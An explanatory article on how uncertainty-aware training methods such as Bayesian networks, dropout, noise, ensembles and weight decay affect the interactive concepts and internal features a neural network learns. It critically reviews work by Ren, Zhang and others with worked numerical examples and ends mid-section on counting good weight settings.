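# How Bayesian training, dropout, noise, ensembling and weight penalties change the concepts a neural network learns

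## What does it mean for a network to encode a concept, and what is uncertainty-aware training?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Modern networks have so many weights that very different settings can reach the same low loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats this as a safety problem because several algorithms can fit the training data equally well, and the one that training finds determines how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training examples. Inductive bias is the usual name for whatever makes training more likely to find one solution than another.

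Uncertainty-aware training is an umbrella term for several well-known methods that change that preference. Bayesian inference, dropout and added noise train the network to work despite uncertainty in its weights, internal units or inputs. Ensembling averages several networks, and weight penalties discourage large weights. If two solutions fit the data equally well, can the choice of method decide which concepts the network uses?

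In a two-layer linear network, the hidden representation can provably change without changing the output. The network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden layer $h = W_1x$, then multiplies that by $W_2$ to get the output. If we replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix, the two changes cancel. Every input still gives the same output, but the hidden layer now holds $Qh$. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that the freedom to choose hidden representations is nearly unlimited. In one example, the weights solve the task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items form the shape of an elephant. Among solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, however, the hidden representations can differ only by rotations and reflections, so the data alone determine how similar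 two inputs look in the hidden layer.

Practical networks are not linear, but *Learning the identity* (2026) makes the underlying point for deep networks in general: the input–output function does not fully determine the internal representation, and initialisation and training determine the rest. The linear example also shows why "concept" needs a definition. Some researchers use the word for something in the hidden layer, which changes greatly between $h$ and $Qh$, and others use it for something in the relation between input and output, which stays the same.

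### Concepts as interactions between inputs

A group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University looks for concepts by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Let the input $x$ consist of $n$ variables, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. For any subset $T$ of them, $x_T$ is the input with the variables in $T$ left alone and neutral baseline values in place of the rest. The network's output on this masked input, as a single number, is $v(x_T)$. For a classifier it is usually the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, then measure the effect of a set $S$ of variables with a formula that John Harsanyi introduced in game theory in 1963:

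$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

The alternating signs subtract whatever the smaller subsets already explain, leaving the part of the output that appears only when all the variables in $S$ are present. This is why the group describes the relation as a logical AND. If $I(S)$ is clearly different from zero, $S$ is an interactive concept. The number of variables in $S$ is its order, which serves as the measure of its complexity.

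Suppose a classifier scores a film review that reads, in full, "not very good". The outputs below are invented and give the log-odds that the review is positive.

| Words left visible | Output $v$ | Calculation | $I(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| not | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.0 | −0.5 |
| very | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.0 | 0.1 |
| good | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.0 | 2.0 |
| not, very | −0.4 | −0.4 + 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.0 | 0.0 |
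| not, good | −1.0 | −1.0 + 0.5 − 2.0 + 0.0 | −2.5 |
| very, good | 3.0 | 3.0 − 0.1 − 2.0 + 0.0 | 0.9 |
| not, very, good | −0.5 | −0.5 + 0.4 + 1.0 − 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 − 0.0 | −0.5 |

The pair "not, good" has a strong negative effect that neither word has alone, so it is an interactive concept of order 2. The pair "not, very" adds nothing to the separate effects of its words, so it is not a concept. The triple has a modest effect of its own, because "not" cancels part of the boost that "very" gives to "good". A score for single words would hide most of this. For example, the Shapley value, a widely used score of that kind, splits each $I(S)$ equally among the words in $S$. This gives "good" a score of about 1.03, which does not show its conflict with "not".

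The effects in the last column add up to −0.5, which is the output for the full review. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) restate the general theorem in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. For every way of masking the input, the output equals the output on the fully masked input plus the effects of all the sets still visible. This identity holds for any function, including a network with random weights, so it is not evidence that a network has learned anything resembling concepts.

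The more substantial claim is sparsity, meaning that only a few of the $2^n$ subsets of an input's $n$ variables tend to have sizeable effects in a trained network. The paper's cut-off for a salient effect is 5% of the largest one. The proof needs three conditions: effects vanish above some maximum order, the average output rises as more of the input becomes visible, and confidence does not collapse on masked inputs. Since the first condition rules out the most complex concepts, we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular training method would have removed them.

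Later work adds an OR version, in which any one of the variables is enough to produce the effect. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies both versions to language models of up to about 14 billion parameters, where a single prompt usually yields 50 to 150 interactions. In one example, "strong" and "spatial" together raise the score of "variation" as the next word. In another, either "fly" or "airspace" lowers the score of "rules".

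### Concepts as directions inside the network

The other meaning of "concept" concerns what the network computes on the way to its output. For each input, every neuron in a layer produces a number, called its activation, and the layer's activations form a vector. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that stands for some property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present.

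It is harder to say which properties should count as features. Elhage and colleagues lean towards properties that would each reliably have their own neuron in a sufficiently large network, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular. Counting any function of the input would be too broad, while counting only properties that people can understand could exclude features that networks use, since a network that predicts protein structure may rely on chemistry nobody has yet described.

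Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, which causes some interference between the features.

A layer with two neurons can represent five features as directions spaced 72 degrees apart, like the spokes of a regular pentagon. Projecting the activations onto a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the remaining two read −0.81. Those four features are absent, so their readings are interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the interference and leaves feature 1 at 0.69. When features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel, and the same procedure gives zero for both. It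 also gives 0.31 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent from the input. The scheme therefore works only when features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, because each neuron is one axis of the plane and most of the feature directions point partly along both axes.

Larger layers can represent many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes superposition as the regime in which a layer represents far more features than it has neurons, but the number of features active at any moment is far smaller than the number of neurons.

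Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, if a two-neuron layer represents two features in directions at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, distinguish superposition from polysemanticity by estimating the number of effective features per neuron, where a value above one indicates superposition.

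To count features, researchers first have to find them, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder: a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a short list of ingredients. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a usually longer vector of coefficients $c$, and turns those back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

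$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the rows $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ are the candidate features. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$. The squared error favours accurate reconstruction, and the penalty on the sum of the coefficients favours using only a few of them at a time. Every row of $M$ has fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the features longer and the coefficients smaller, without using fewer coefficients. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

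A direction found this way may not mean anything. To check, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model to describe what they share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, but often worse than simple baselines at detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance. They also point out that a reconstruction carries less information than the original activations. A feature that disappears from an autoencoder's list may therefore still be in the network.

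The matrix $Q$ can change every feature direction in the hidden layer, but it leaves every $I(S)$ unchanged because Harsanyi's formula uses only the network's outputs. A finding about interactive concepts therefore may not hold for features, and vice versa.

### Five ways to train under uncertainty

The simplest of the five methods is the L2 penalty, often called weight decay. It adds the sum of squared weights to the average loss over the $N$ training examples:

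$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(w) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

Training with an L2 penalty is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior over the weights and keeping only the most probable weight setting once the data are known. Let $\ell_i$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, and let the prior, the distribution over weights before any data arrive, be Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the distribution over weights given the data, is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data. Taking the negative logarithm of that product shows that the most probable weights minimise $\sum_i \ell_i(w) + \lVert w\rVert^2/2s^2$. This is the L2 objective with $\lambda = 1/(2Ns^2)$. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) note this equivalence in *Weight Uncertainty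 in Neural Networks*, and add that a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, gives the L1 penalty on absolute values.

Bayesian inference proper keeps the whole posterior and averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its probability. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of practical size. Variational methods instead choose a manageable distribution $q$ and bring it as close to the posterior as they can, by minimising

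$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w)\,\Vert\,p(w)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\right]$$

The second term is the expected loss on the data $\mathcal{D}$ when the weights come at random from $q$. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior $p$. In a mean-field variational network, $q$ gives each weight its own independent Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Each training step draws a random set of weights, computes the loss, and adjusts both numbers. With the zero-mean Gaussian prior from above, the KL term for one weight is

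$$\frac{\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2}{2s^2} + \log\frac{s}{\sigma_j} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The $\mu_j^2$ part is an L2 penalty on the mean, which *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) calls "a form of weight decay". The plain penalty lacks the logarithm, which grows without limit as $\sigma_j$ shrinks to zero, so the network can make a weight very precise only by accepting a larger penalty. In their paper on Bayesian networks, Ren and colleagues argue that complex interactive concepts are weaker in this setting.

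Ensembling has no new objective at all. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train $M$ networks separately, by default five, each on the full data but from a different random start, and average their predicted probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y\mid x, w_m)$$

Averaging an ensemble's predictions doesn't change its individual members, although the recipe's optional step of training on slightly altered inputs does. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) presents ensembles as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, since the members sample different regions of the space of weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues are more cautious about this link, because Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and gradually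 settles on it, whereas an ensemble keeps combining its members and can do better when none of them is true.

Dropout gets something like an ensemble out of one network. In the method of Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, each training case uses a randomly thinned version of the network. A mask $r$ of zeros and ones multiplies the activations $y$ of a layer,

$$r_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p), \qquad \tilde{y} = r * y,$$

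and training minimises the expected loss over masks. Here $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit; many other authors quote the probability of dropping it. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ thinned versions, all sharing the same weights. At test time every unit stays on, and multiplying the weights by $p$ approximates the average over all those versions.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout training can also be read as variational inference. Here $q$ is the distribution of weight matrices that dropout produces by randomly keeping each column or setting it to zero. With this $q$, estimating the expected data loss in the variational objective with one random mask per example gives the ordinary dropout loss. The KL term is approximately a weighted sum of squared weights, so the whole objective is dropout plus an L2 penalty. The approximated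 posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process, which defines a probability distribution over functions through several layers.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues dispute the Bayesian interpretation of dropout and find the ensemble interpretation more plausible. They argue that a posterior has to depend on the data, while engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. Dropout also removes all of a unit's outgoing weights at once, whereas a mean-field network perturbs each weight independently, and this difference matters for any claim about concepts. Ren and colleagues explicitly exclude dropout-based Bayesian networks from their argument about complex concepts, so a shared Bayesian derivation is not enough to extend their result to dropout.

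The last method adds Gaussian noise, most simply to the inputs, and minimises the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\ell(w;\,x+\xi)\right]$. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does when the noise is small, with variance $\eta^2$ and squared error $E$ as the loss. Expand the output $y(x+\xi)$ as a Taylor series. The terms linear in the noise average to zero. One of the quadratic terms contains second derivatives, but it is multiplied by the gap between the output and the average target, which is itself negligible at the minimum. What is left is

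$$E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{k,i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Adding small noise to the inputs during training acts as a penalty on how steeply the outputs respond to the inputs. Noise can also go into the hidden activations or the weights. Dropout is multiplicative noise on the activations that either keeps each one or sets it to zero. A mean-field network has noise on its weights, and training adjusts the amount for each weight.

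In the two-layer linear network, the effect of noise on the hidden representation depends on where the noise is added. The network's slope is the product $W_2W_1$, from which $Q$ cancels, so input noise does not favor one hidden representation over another. Weight noise adds a term to the expected loss that grows with the hidden activations and the entries of $W_2$, and $Q$ changes both. Braun and colleagues prove that in these networks, robustness to weight noise, but not to input noise, forces the hidden layer to reflect the task.

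### Simple, robust and desired

Discussions of these methods can easily confuse three properties of a concept. One is simplicity, which can be measured by the order of an interactive concept or by the size of the weights, among other ways. A strong response to a single input variable is simple by the first measure, because it has order 1, but may not be by the second, because it may need large weights. The term "simplicity bias", which refers to the tendency of training to find simple solutions first, therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

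A concept is brittle if a slight change to the inputs or weights greatly alters its effect on the output, and robust if it doesn't. Intuitively, simple concepts should be more robust because they have fewer parts that can fail. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies: ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. This still needs to be tested in networks, because even an order-1 concept is brittle if it depends on the exact value of one pixel.

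Whether a concept is desired depends on the developer's purpose and can't be determined from the network alone. For example, a classifier for chest X-rays might learn to recognise a hospital's stamp in the corner because that hospital treats the sickest patients. The stamp is a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. It is easy to detect and hardly affected by noise. A warning that applies only when a patient has four particular conditions at once is complex and fails if any of them is missing from the record, but it may be what doctors need. Apart from the training labels, the five objectives contain no information about which of the two concepts the developer wants to keep.

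## Why do networks with uncertain weights learn fewer complex concepts?

A mean-field variational network draws new weights at every training step, so what it learns must still work when the weights change slightly. In their 2023 paper on Bayesian networks, Ren and colleagues argue that this makes the network less likely to learn complex concepts. The effect of a concept fluctuates more under noise when the concept needs many input variables, and training gives less strength to effects that fluctuate. Here, "concept" means an interactive concept, and its complexity is its order, the number of input variables it needs.

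The argument gives good reason to expect a noisy network to learn simple concepts rather than complex ones when either would work for the task, but much less reason to expect it to drop a complex concept that the task requires.

### From noisy weights to noisy inputs

Weight noise is hard to analyse directly because it enters at every layer. Ren and colleagues therefore replace the Bayesian network with a surrogate, an ordinary network of the same architecture with weights fixed at the means $\mu_j$ and Gaussian noise added to its inputs and lower-layer features. They tune the noise one layer at a time, starting with the amount of input noise that best reproduces the spread of first-layer activations in the Bayesian network. They then freeze the input noise, choose the first-layer noise that best reproduces the spread of second-layer activations, and continue upwards.

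They tested this on four small networks. Three are perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers. Each hidden layer has 100 neurons, and the largest of these networks has roughly 110,000 weights. The fourth is LeNet, an early convolutional network of similar scale. The error in the table is the KL divergence between the two networks' last-layer features. The baseline is a single Gaussian that gives every feature the same mean and variance.

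| Network | Data | Error of surrogate | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer perceptron | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.16 | 21.38 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.06 | 19.68 |
| 8-layer perceptron | Census (income records) | 0.11 | 4.79 |
| 8-layer perceptron | TV news (broadcast features) | 0.16 | 4.50 |

The surrogate fits well, although the baseline is easy to beat. When fitting the noise, Ren and colleagues also treated the features as Gaussian and ignored any dependence between them. The low errors therefore show that the surrogate reproduces how much each feature varies, but not whether it reproduces how features vary together. This matters because a high-order concept depends on many variables at once.

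### Why noise affects high-order concepts more

In this analysis, masking a variable means moving it a fixed distance $\tau$ towards its average value. The simplest approximation to the effect of a concept $S$ is then a product with one factor for each of its $s$ variables. Without noise every factor equals 1. Noise $\epsilon_i$ on the inputs, with standard deviation $\sigma$, changes the effect to

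$$I(S\mid x+\epsilon) = U\prod_{i\in S}\left(1+\frac{\epsilon_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $U$ is the effect without noise. The factors are independent, and each has mean 1 and mean square $1+\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Multiplying them gives

$$\mathbb{E}[I] = U, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[I] = U^2\left[\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{s}-1\right]$$

The average effect is the same at every order, but the variance grows with each variable that the concept needs.

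Ren and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which is true of the formula, but when the noise is small the variance is close to $U^2 s\,\sigma^2/\tau^2$, which is linear in the order. They tested input noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.5$. At that ratio, an order-10 concept should have only about 10 times the variance of an order-1 concept of the same strength, yet the variance they measured rose exponentially with order.

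Some of the extra rise probably comes from Harsanyi's formula itself, which computes an order-$s$ effect by adding and subtracting the network's outputs on $2^s$ masked inputs. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the noise on these outputs is independent, the variance of the effect is $2^s$ times that of a single output, or 1,024 times at order 10. When the noise comes from uncertain weights, the factor is presumably smaller, because a single draw of weights produces all the masked outputs and their noise is therefore not independent.

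The Bayesian paper also proves a more general theorem, which allows the variables to enter the effect as squares or higher powers. Under this theorem, adding variables to a concept always raises the variance of the corresponding terms, but the increase isn't guaranteed to be exponential if the added variables enter only linearly.

### How training divides the work between concepts

The last part of the argument treats learning as a regression. Write the network's output as $\sum_S U_S C_S$, where $U_S$ is the strength of a concept and $C_S$ is its activation, which fluctuates around 1 when all its variables are visible. For an input with target $y^*$, training chooses the strengths that minimise

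$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\Big(y^*-\sum_S U_S\,C_S(x+\epsilon)\Big)^2\right]$$

If the activations are independent of each other, setting the derivative for each $U_S$ to zero gives

$$U_S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C_S]}{\mathrm{Var}[C_S]}\Big(y^*-\sum_T U_T\,\mathbb{E}[C_T]\Big)$$

The bracket is the unexplained part of the target and is the same for every concept, so each concept's strength is proportional to the mean of its activation divided by the activation's variance.

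Suppose $\sigma/\tau = 0.2$, the target is 1, and three concepts of orders 1, 5 and 10 could each explain the output alone. Without noise, any three strengths that add up to 1 would fit perfectly. The numbers below follow from the equations above, but Ren and colleagues don't report them.

| Order | Variance of activation | Strength with all three available | Strength as the only concept |
|---|---|---|---|
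| 1 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

The order-10 concept receives a strength of only 0.06 when simpler concepts can also explain the output, but keeps 0.68 when it is the only one that can. Noise therefore shifts strength between concepts that can replace each other far more than it removes a concept the task needs.

Reducing the noise sharpens this contrast. At $\sigma/\tau = 0.1$, the three concepts receive 0.77, 0.15 and 0.07 when they compete, almost the same as before, because the split depends on the ratios of their variances. The order-10 concept on its own now keeps 0.91. So even a little noise can determine which of several equivalent concepts a network uses, while barely affecting a concept that has no substitute.

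### Where the argument could fail

Ren and colleagues justify the independence assumption by saying that two random concepts usually overlap little. This is doubtful for the concepts that matter most here, because with 12 input variables, the number in their image experiments, any two concepts of order 7 share at least two variables. But overlap does not necessarily weaken the conclusion. If the order-1 variable in the example belongs to the order-5 concept, and the order-10 concept contains all five of those variables, the same loss gives strengths of 0.96, 0 and 0. The two larger concepts get zero strength because they fluctuate with the smallest one and add more noise.

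A more serious limitation is that the regression considers one input at a time, with all its variables visible. On a single input, any active concept can replace any other. Real training sets contain many inputs, and the concepts are not interchangeable across all of them. For example, a rule that requires ten conditions and a rule that requires only one of them give the same result when all ten hold, but different results in many other cases. How much a noisy network can simplify depends on how often the training data include such cases.

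The network can also reduce its own noise. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian network has to lower its weight uncertainty to some extent if the task requires complex concepts, and they note that a standard network is a Bayesian network with no uncertainty. In the variational objective, halving the standard deviation of one weight raises its KL term by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69. This increase counts once per weight, while the reduction in error adds up over every training example that needs the concept. In the calculation above, halving the noise reduces the squared error of the order-10 concept alone from 0.32 to 0.09. With enough examples of this kind, the total reduction in error outweighs the increase in the KL term, so the pressure against complex concepts should weaken as the relevant data grow.

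The argument is also specific to mean-field networks, whose weights vary independently. In an exact posterior, weights can vary together, so that a change in one compensates for a change in another. A concept may then remain stable even though each weight it depends on is uncertain.

### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues compared Bayesian and standard networks in three ways on the same four datasets, and high-order concepts were much weaker in the Bayesian network each time. First, they built a standard network from the mean weights of a trained Bayesian one. Second, they added noise to the weights of a trained standard network, using the average noise level in each layer of the trained Bayesian network. Third, they trained a network of each kind separately and compared the two at equal training accuracy, plotting the result for LeNet on CIFAR-10. The paper shows the differences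 only in plots and does not state their size.

Only the comparison of separately trained networks tests what a network learns. In the other two comparisons, the Bayesian and standard versions share the same central weights, so any difference comes from noise at prediction time. The Bayesian output is also an average of the probabilities from ten draws of the weights. Averaging can cancel effects that vary from draw to draw, even if every drawn network has strong high-order concepts.

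The comparison at equal training accuracy has a different weakness because it measures strength by the average absolute size of the effects on the log-odds, without adjusting for the overall size of the outputs. Two networks can be equally accurate while one is less confident, and the less confident network tends to have smaller effects at every order. In their 2024 work on training dynamics, the group divides by overall strength to avoid a similar problem. Without that adjustment, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a shift from complex to simple concepts and how much comes from lower confidence.

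Two further experiments support the claim that losing complex concepts may be an advantage. The first measured how well concepts in standard eight-layer perceptrons carry over from training data to test data. The score compares the average effects of all concepts of a given order on the two sets, and equals 1 if the averages are identical. It fell as concepts became more complex, from 0.80 at order 1 to 0.55 at order 5 and 0.38 at order 9 on the Census data, and from 0.82 to 0.39 and then 0.15 on the TV news data. Some of this decline could be measurement noise, since high-order effects fluctuate more and their averages would differ between two samples anyway.

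The other experiment tested the networks on inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. After 20 attack steps, with each input changing by at most 0.1 standard deviations, the Bayesian network classified 77.5% of the Census cases correctly, compared with 75.2% for the standard network built from its mean weights. On TV news, the figures were 53.5% and 50.5%. These gains are small, and the experiment did not test whether weaker complex concepts caused them. Results for Bayesian networks are less favourable under stronger attacks.

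### Do interactions deserve the name "concept"?

All of these results assume that an interaction effect represents something the network has learned. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, considered whether the effects could instead be "just a mathematical transformation" with no further meaning, since the effects always add up to the output. They reasoned that genuine concepts should be few, recur across inputs and networks, and push predictions in a consistent direction.

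The networks tested ranged from small perceptrons to image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights in its standard form. A typical input produced about 20 to 80 salient concepts. For a given category, a dictionary of 30 to 100 concepts covered more than 60–80% of the salient concepts in individual inputs. When two networks learned the same task, between 50% and 95% of the salient concepts in one were also salient in the other, compared with a usual overlap below 5% between random sets of the same size. The strongest concepts were the most likely to be shared. A salient concept also tended to push inputs of the same category in the same direction, with an average consistency above 0.8 on a scale where an even split scores 0.5.

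This is good evidence that the effects aren't arbitrary. But the random comparison is easy to beat, because most subsets of the variables are of middle order and a few individually important variables could account for much of the overlap between two networks. Comparing random sets with the same mix of orders would have been more informative, particularly for complex concepts.

Li and Zhang also found conditions in which transferable concepts do not emerge. Training a five-layer perceptron with random labels or noisy inputs made its concepts less consistent and less likely to recur across inputs. When they coloured bird photographs so that birds were always blue and backgrounds always red, the networks relied mostly on single patches and hardly combined them. A network with many low-order concepts may therefore have learned either a robust rule or a shortcut.

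In their paper on the sparsity theorem, Ren and colleagues also found evidence of sparsity in three language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They analysed ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. Of the 1,024 possible interactions among the ten words, about 29 were salient in OPT-1.3B, 30 in Aquila-7B and 51 in LLaMA-7B. The highest-order effects were usually close to zero. These models had ordinary weights, so a Bayesian method may have few very complex interactions to remove, at least in this setting.

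The measured complexity of a concept also depends on the baseline that researchers use to mask a variable. Take a network that outputs 1 if at least one of ten patches shows blue sky and 0 otherwise. If the baseline for a missing patch is "not blue", Harsanyi's formula gives every non-empty set of patches an effect of 1 or −1, which makes 1,023 effects across orders 1 to 10. If we swap the two states, so that "blue" is the baseline and "not blue" counts as present, the same function has a single interaction of order 10. Ren and colleagues discuss the sky as a case where the formula produces many interactions from what could be one concept. The later OR version handles this case better, but researchers must also choose how to divide the output between AND and OR effects.

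The Bayesian experiments use a particularly mild form of masking. Ren and colleagues rescale every input to have standard deviation 1, then mask it by moving it half a unit towards its average. A pixel two standard deviations from the average is still one and a half away after masking, so much of the original information may remain. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they also kept 52 of the 64 patches masked throughout and measured interactions among the other 12. For MNIST, they likewise sampled 12 of 49 patches. The results therefore describe how a few central patches interact when the rest of the image is altered.

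A concept's order also doesn't match what people would call simple. A patch in the CIFAR-10 tests contains 16 pixels, so an order-1 concept can be an intricate pattern within one patch. Dividing the image more finely would turn that pattern into a higher-order concept. Conversely, the task of checking whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones is easy to explain, but the answer depends on every digit. Ren and colleagues list this as a task where interactions may not be sparse. A network with fewer high-order concepts is simpler in the sense that fewer inputs have to act together, but it isn't necessarily easier to understand.

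Interactive concepts depend only on a network's outputs, so the Bayesian result does not show whether weight noise changes the features inside the network. Li and Zhang conclude that it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network, and the sparsity paper describes the definition of a concept as an open problem. The evidence supports the more limited reading that interactions are a reproducible description of how inputs combine to affect the output, for a chosen baseline and a chosen division of the input.

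### Ordinary training also starts with simple concepts

Networks learn low-order concepts first even without a Bayesian objective. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked interactions during the training of image classifiers, a network for 3D shapes, and two versions of the language model BERT with about 4 million and 41 million parameters. Before training, most of the interactions' total strength was at middle orders. Random effects would produce this pattern because middle-sized sets are the most numerous. For example, ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one.

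Training then went through two phases. In the first, interactions of middle and high order faded and low-order ones grew. In the second, the networks learned interactions of gradually increasing order. The second phase began around when the gap between training and test loss started to widen, the usual sign of overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues gave a few training images the wrong label, the networks also relied on interactions of much higher order to classify those images than the others.

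Zhang and colleagues note that test accuracy continues to rise during the second phase, as networks learn useful and overfitted concepts at the same time. A method that simply stopped a network from reaching this phase would therefore also stop it from learning some useful concepts.

Ren and colleagues (2024) explain the two phases with a regression similar to the one in the Bayesian paper. They assume that a network's weights are effectively noisy at the start of training and that this noise shrinks during training. Unlike the earlier regression, this one covers every masked version of the input, so replacing a complex concept with a simple one would cause errors on some of them. The noise on an order-$s$ activation has variance $2^s\sigma^2$.

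Suppose, for example, that the correct output is 1 when two variables are both visible and 0 otherwise, so the finished network needs only the order-2 concept. Solving the paper's regression equations for several noise levels, with the output on the fully masked input fixed at 0, gives the following strengths.

| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Strength of each single variable | Strength of the pair |
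|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the noise is high, the network relies more on each single variable than on the pair, even though the single variables give the wrong answer whenever only one of them is visible. As the noise falls, the network comes to rely more on the pair. So imperfect substitutes can weaken a necessary concept, as equivalent ones can, but the concept recovers once the noise is low enough.

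Ren and colleagues found that the theory matched how interaction strength was distributed across orders at different stages of training, in networks including VGG and BERT. The test was easier to pass because they took the final interactions from the trained network itself and chose the noise level at each stage to give the best match. The theory still had to reproduce the shape of the distribution, but it did not predict when the distribution would change.

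If the theory is right, mean-field training and ordinary training differ mainly in how much noise remains at the end. In a standard network the noise falls towards zero, and complex concepts can eventually reach their full strength. A mean-field network keeps some noise for as long as the prior penalizes precise weights, so its learning would stop partway through the same process. Stopping ordinary training early might have a similar effect on the orders of the concepts learned. The comparison at equal training accuracy was meant to control for progress in training, but nobody in this line of work has compared a fully trained Bayesian network with a standard network stopped when its concepts have the same distribution of orders.

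Adding noise to a trained network affects it differently from training it under noise. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the weights of trained image classifiers and found new interactions, mostly of middle order, which were stronger when they added more noise. This appears to conflict with the 2023 comparison, in which adding weight noise to a standard network weakened its high-order concepts. Averaging may explain the difference, since the Bayesian network in that comparison combined ten noisy copies, whose random interactions could partly cancel out.

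Cheng and colleagues also propose a more detailed link between order and generalisation. In their account, the strength of concepts that generalise is greatest at low orders and declines steadily as order increases, while the strength of those that don't is concentrated at middle orders. The two distributions overlap, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this is only a general trend, so some low-order concepts may fail on new data while some middle-order ones generalise well.

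## Does exact Bayesian inference also favour simpler representations?

Exact Bayesian inference favours simpler representations without adding noise to the weights. The posterior probability of a solution depends on how well it fits the data and on how many weight settings produce it. A solution that leaves many weights free to vary occupies more of the space of possible weights than one that needs a precise value for each. When training examples are few, this advantage can outweigh a worse fit, so the network may omit a feature that it would store with more data.

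The clearest example is a tiny network with 18 parameters and six features to store. In this section, "concept" mostly means an internal feature of this kind.

### Counting the good weight settings

Suppose two weights $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1, and the loss exceeds its minimum by $a^2+b^2$. The loss is at its minimum only when both weights are zero, and the settings with an excess loss of at most 0.0001 form a small disc that covers about 0.008% of the square of possible settings. If the excess loss is instead $a^2b^2$, as in a chain of two weights whose product should be zero, the loss is at its minimum whenever either weight is zero. The settings with an excess loss of at most 0.0001 then form a cross that covers about 5.6% of the square, roughly 700 times as much.

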